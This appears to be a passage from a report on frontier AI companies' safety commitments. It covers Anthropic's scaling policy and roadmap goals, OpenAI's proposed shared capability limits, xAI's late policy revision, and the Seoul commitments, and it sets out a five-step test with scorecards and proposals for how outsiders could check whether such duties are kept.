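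Fixing the argument a company must make avoids this problem, because the company can change its controls as attacks change. Anthropic now does this in its recommendations for the industry. At the threshold for automated research, it thinks a developer should have to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. The developer should also be able to show that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model. The weakness is that someone has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, and without third parties each developer judges its own. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge.

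Committing to decide by a fixed date requires the least foresight and is the easiest to check, but it guarantees only that the company will decide. Anthropic's Roadmap goal on data retention had such a deadline, and the company met it by announcing that it would set no new goal.

For state-level theft, it is probably sensible to fix the argument and the decision date now, and to start on the controls that take longest to build without treating the list as final. This is compatible with Karnofsky's view that specific lists make sense where people understand the problem well, as they do for ASL-3, but not yet for higher levels.

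Anthropic may also have overstated how hard the security problem is. To show the difficulty of the higher security levels, it cited RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's five levels is "currently not possible". But for the next thresholds, Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's fourth level. One company working quickly may still be unable to reach the fourth level, but RAND's statement about the fifth is not evidence of that.

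### A limit for everyone

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all the leading developers stop at the same points to get around the collective-action problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

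This proposal resembles Anthropic's 2023 pledge, since it would set the next stopping point before anyone reached it. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve can still hold a company back.

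OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for it as a shared measure and published OpenAI's own scores, although this would help competitors. A model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Its "loss" is higher when it gave a lower probability to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is another way of expressing the average loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

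Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's scores in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that if developers capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

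OpenAI's history suggests this is a real problem. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, despite being almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement to stop just beyond GPT-4's loss would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since Kaplan describes it as based on loss "and other measurements". A limit on loss might still be useful alongside other limits.

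Kaplan also objected that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A shared test would help, as long as nobody trained on it. But it would not solve another problem, raised by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, which is that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If he is right, developers could agree on a limit of 0.70 today without knowing whether it was far too cautious or far too late. Anthropic had the same problem with its own thresholds.

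These are objections to the measure, and Kaplan did not reject agreed limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other things to track: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A limit based on the first would be closer to the danger Anthropic worries about most, but harder to define than one based on loss. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's two essays on shared limits do not mention outside checks.

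## How can an outsider judge whether such a duty has been kept?

An outsider can quickly judge whether a company has kept a duty to publish something by a set date. This is much harder when the company decides for itself whether a model has triggered the duty, or keeps the required work secret. Of the four duties tested below, xAI fulfilled one late, Anthropic postponed one and withdrew another, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Seoul signatories are keeping the fourth. Published scorecards measure what companies wrote or disclosed, and rarely whether they delivered on time. Anthropic has more internal checks than most developers, but it does not appear to have published any of the yearly outside reviews that its policy calls for.

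### A test in five steps

The test needs only public documents and some patience.

1. Copy the exact wording of the promise and note the date of the document. If the company worded it in several ways, keep them all.
2. Work out when it fell due. If the trigger was an event or a capability, find the earliest and latest dates on which it could have happened.
3. List what the company had to produce, and how good it had to be.
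4. Look for evidence that the company produced it, and note who supplied the evidence.
5. Record every amendment, with its date and the company's reason.

Outsiders need old versions of a policy to check a promise, because companies often replace the page on which they made it. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, along with copies of some versions marked up to show what changed. In mid-2026, it listed marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 2.1, in which it withdrew its pledge to define the next safety level in advance. Anyone checking that pledge has to compare two long documents or find the note on the last page.

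Duties triggered by a model's capabilities are the hardest for outsiders to check, because usually the company knows when a model has reached the trigger and outsiders do not. Zinner found Anthropic's declaration about automated research only in its prospectus, which a company not selling shares might not have had to write.

The test ends in one of five verdicts. The company kept the duty, kept it late, changed it before it fell due, or withdrew it, or else the duty is not assessable because public evidence cannot settle the matter. A changed duty still leaves something to check, whereas a withdrawn one leaves nothing comparable. (A company that lets the date pass and never delivers, as several Seoul signatories had done with their frameworks by December 2025, has simply missed it. None of the four cases below needs that verdict.)

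### Which text counts?

Suppose Northfield AI, the fictional company with the yearly reviews, promises in January to publish a new threshold for cyberattacks by 1 June. On 20 May it moves the date to 1 December. On 1 November it publishes a threshold that rewords an old one.

Northfield was five months late under the original text of its commitment. Under the text in force on 1 June, nothing was due that day, and Northfield met the new deadline a month early. But it failed to meet the purpose of the promise, which was to prepare for more dangerous models, because the new threshold added nothing.

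All three answers are correct, but they suit different people. An auditor or regulator will normally apply the text in force, since a company can't breach a rule it has properly changed. Someone who relied on the promise in January, such as an engineer who joined Northfield because of it, will care about the original text. Someone who wants to know whether the public is safer needs to look at the purpose.

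Each standard can also mislead. If outsiders judge by the text in force, a company that can amend its own promises can always avoid failing. If they judge by the original text, a sensible postponement counts against the company as much as a lazy one. If they judge by purpose, they have to guess what the company intended, and critics may read their own wishes into it. The best approach is probably to start with the original text, state what changed and why, and consider the purpose only where the company explained it.

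### Four duties tested

Anthropic pledged to set thresholds and warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4 by the first warning sign for ASL-3. It has not published when that sign appeared, but the latest plausible date is 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. By then it had published the thresholds but no evaluations, and it had withdrawn the pledge on 31 March 2025 as needlessly complex. Under the original text, Anthropic therefore delivered one of the two things it had pledged, possibly late, although the policy in force when it released the model required neither. Either way, the thresholds alone only partly served the pledge's purpose of having guardrails ready for the next model.

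One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals was to finish the first phase of its mock secure research environment, an inventory and a preliminary analysis, by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to free staff for other security work. The only evidence of the result is its own update of 19 October, where Anthropic reports that it made the inventory and describes other work that probably covers the analysis, but does not mention the analysis itself.

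Anthropic's purpose is fairly clear in this case, because in February it wrote that each project should lead to "a working answer to the key open questions" within six months. The main question was how much extreme security would reduce productivity. By October, Anthropic was running workloads to measure this effect but had not published an answer.

In Paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, the signatories promised to "continually invest" in getting better at managing risk. This duty is continuous and doesn't require a specific product, so it is hard for an outsider to check. Companies can offer lists of activities as evidence, such as Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page, which mentions outside evaluations, testing before release and research on future risks. The list is good evidence that Anthropic does this work, but not that it is getting better at it. An outsider could recognise an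 extreme breach, such as a company closing its safety team and stopping testing, but couldn't confirm that an ordinary company was complying.

xAI's revision of its February 2025 draft policy was due in May and seems to have appeared in August. xAI did not amend its promise in the meantime, so the revision seems to have been late under both the original text and the text in force.

xAI did worse on the purpose of its commitment than on its deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. The draft had also committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. In July, between the deadline and the revision, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have had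 good reasons for dropping the thresholds, since those in a draft can easily be set at the wrong level. But someone who checked only the dates would record a three-month delay and miss the more important change.

| Duty | Original text | Text in force on the original due date | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-level pledge | Thresholds published, tests not | Nothing due, if the date fell after March 2025 | Partly served | Withdrawn |
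| Mock secure research environment, first phase | Four and a half months late | Nothing due; later date met, by Anthropic's account | Partly served | Changed before it fell due |
| Seoul commitments, paragraph V | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Not assessable |
| xAI's revised policy | About three months late | About three months late | Doubtful | Kept late |

These four are not a representative sample. Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks better than its bug bounty does would be rated "kept" without qualification, although Anthropic was the judge there too.

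### What the scorecards measure

Two large studies have scored companies on their safety promises, one by reading the promises and the other by looking for proof of what companies did.

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each company gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

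Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is higher than any company's actual score because no company is best on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other's practices, though a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

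For promises that fall due later, these scores measure how firmly a company has committed itself, not whether it delivers. A company earns credit for a promise when it publishes the framework, and the method has no provision for removing that credit if the company later misses the deadline. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is or whether the company follows it. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share its evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's result does not cover the Roadmap.

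The other study covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies from July 2023 onwards, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the commitments' own words. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found documents it had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

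The 16 companies averaged 53%, from 83% for OpenAI down to 13% for Apple. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

A score of zero is hard to interpret, because the company may have done nothing or may have done the work without disclosing it. The second is quite likely for security, where details can help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A score of 1 does not show that the promise changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it.

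This method suits duties that are already due because it checks for results, but it does so only once. If two companies promised a report by 1 March 2024, and one published it on time and the other in November, both would score 1. A third company whose report was due in January 2025 would score 0 without being late. To judge progression duties, researchers would need to add the due date, the delivery date and any amendments to each row.

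Neither scorecard would have detected Anthropic's withdrawal of the next-level pledge. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of the policy that no longer contained the pledge, and the White House commitments never included it.

### Checks inside a company

Much of the evidence stays inside the company, so it matters who can check it there. Anthropic is a good example because it has described its arrangements in more detail than most companies.

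Anthropic must commission a third party about once a year to review its compliance. The reviewer could check, for instance, whether Risk Reports came out on time and whether the changelog recorded each amendment. But the review covers only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had announced it was retiring its alignment goal but would not have to assess whether it should have retired the goal.

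Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish this review, and there is no sign that it has published one. Its log of policy changes up to May 2026 does not mention any. The commitment was already in the May 2025 version of the policy, so Anthropic should have commissioned at least one review by now, but outsiders can't confirm that it has.

The closest public evidence is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance. Besides the late and imperfect tests, Anthropic admitted replacing the autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause may have required an update. The review was valuable because outsiders could not easily have found these lapses, but Anthropic also decided by itself that none of them mattered much.

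Other developers promise less. In SaferAI's study, seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic has since moved closer to such a commitment. Its current policy requires outside reviewers of a Risk Report to protect confidential information but does not otherwise restrict what they publish.

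Employees can see things that a yearly reviewer will not. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a member of the board. Anthropic must investigate, document what it finds and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, it published a process for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

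Anthropic's system for reporting noncompliance is serious, but it has two gaps for progression duties. First, if a report is true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board but only "may" tell the public. Second, employees can report only noncompliance, and neither missing a Roadmap goal nor weakening a promise through the proper procedure breaches the policy. An employee could therefore report Anthropic for hiding a missed goal, but not for missing it.

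Requiring board approval makes it harder to drop a promise on a whim, but the board decides whether the new text is acceptable, not whether the company followed the old one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more useful powers over evidence, because it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, but that review can be private. The Trust also writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's yearly *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which measures the company's progress against its charter, not against the deadlines in its safety policy.

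The public has so far learned more from Anthropic's own disclosures than from any of these checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had disclosed the eleven-month lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. His approval depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst, which readers cannot check.

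### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Accenture, a consulting firm, was an early partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments.

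Such evaluators could fill the biggest gaps in the five-step test by finding out when a model first showed a warning sign, or by reading the inventory that Anthropic says it made. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work.

An early example shows how much outsiders still depend on the company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers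 therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

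Anthropic does not allow reviewers of its Risk Reports to have financial interests in the company, or to be related to, romantically involved with or living with its staff. This answers part of this objection, though friendships and shared offices are still possible. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but an evaluator needs only access and the freedom to publish to report whether the company met a deadline. The main weakness is that Anthropic can withdraw that access, which might make an evaluator hesitate to publish a harsh verdict.

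### Writing duties that people can check

Better drafting would make such a duty much easier to judge. Paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, for example, could have read: "By 1 March each year, we will run our current tests for dangerous capabilities and our tests from two years ago on the same model, and publish the difference in results. An outside evaluator named in advance will confirm the results. We will announce any change to this promise at least 60 days before it takes effect."

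The redrafted paragraph names a deliverable, a comparison due on 1 March, so whether the duty has been kept is a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. They also suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done.

The objection to promising a specific product is that it can become pointless, and staff may produce it instead of something more useful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has defended Anthropic's policy changes as necessary for flexibility. But a company can name the product and leave the method open. For its jailbreak goal, Anthropic promised a report comparing two sets of results but didn't say how it would find the jailbreaks.

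Anthropic made its safeguards less specific in 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from that time, accepted that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance and argued that procedural checks therefore mattered far more. It argued that strong third-party auditing would be better than leaving the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

An outside judge costs money, needs access to secrets and may be hard to find, since few people have the expertise and many of them have friends at the companies. For a dated promise, though, the judge could publish just the verdict and the date, which would reveal very little to competitors. Appointing the judge for a fixed term would also help, because the company couldn't end the arrangement after an unwelcome verdict.

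Requiring notice before a company amends a commitment stops it from escaping a deadline at the last moment, but sometimes makes a reasonable decision look like a failure. Anthropic set the 15 May deadline for its mock research environment only 43 days beforehand, so under a 60-day notice rule it could not have moved the date. It would have had to report a missed goal and explain that other security work was more urgent. That seems acceptable, as long as people read the explanation before they criticise the miss. The rule should not apply to changes that strengthen a commitment, and it would need an exception for emergencies, with a published reason.

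A duty that depends on a capability could also have a final date. G42, for instance, could promise to define its next threshold when a model reaches the current one or by the end of 2027, whichever comes first. Outsiders would then know when to check for the new threshold, even if the company never announced that a model had reached the current one. A final date might make the company spend time on a capability that is still far away, so it works better for written thresholds and tests than for expensive safeguards.

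A developer could help outsiders check its duties by publishing a list of those still open. Each entry would give the original wording, the due date or trigger, the person responsible, the evidence so far and any changes. Anthropic already does much of this for its Roadmap goals, but not for the duties in its policy. If it listed the yearly compliance review, readers could at least see when the last one took place.

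Such a list could tell attackers which protections are unfinished, and Anthropic redacts its public Roadmap partly for that reason, but a general title and a date would usually reveal little. Companies may also fear legal trouble if they write down every duty. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. The more serious risk is that companies will promise less once everyone can see which duties they miss. Companies could reduce that risk by first listing the duties they have already published, which would require no new promises.
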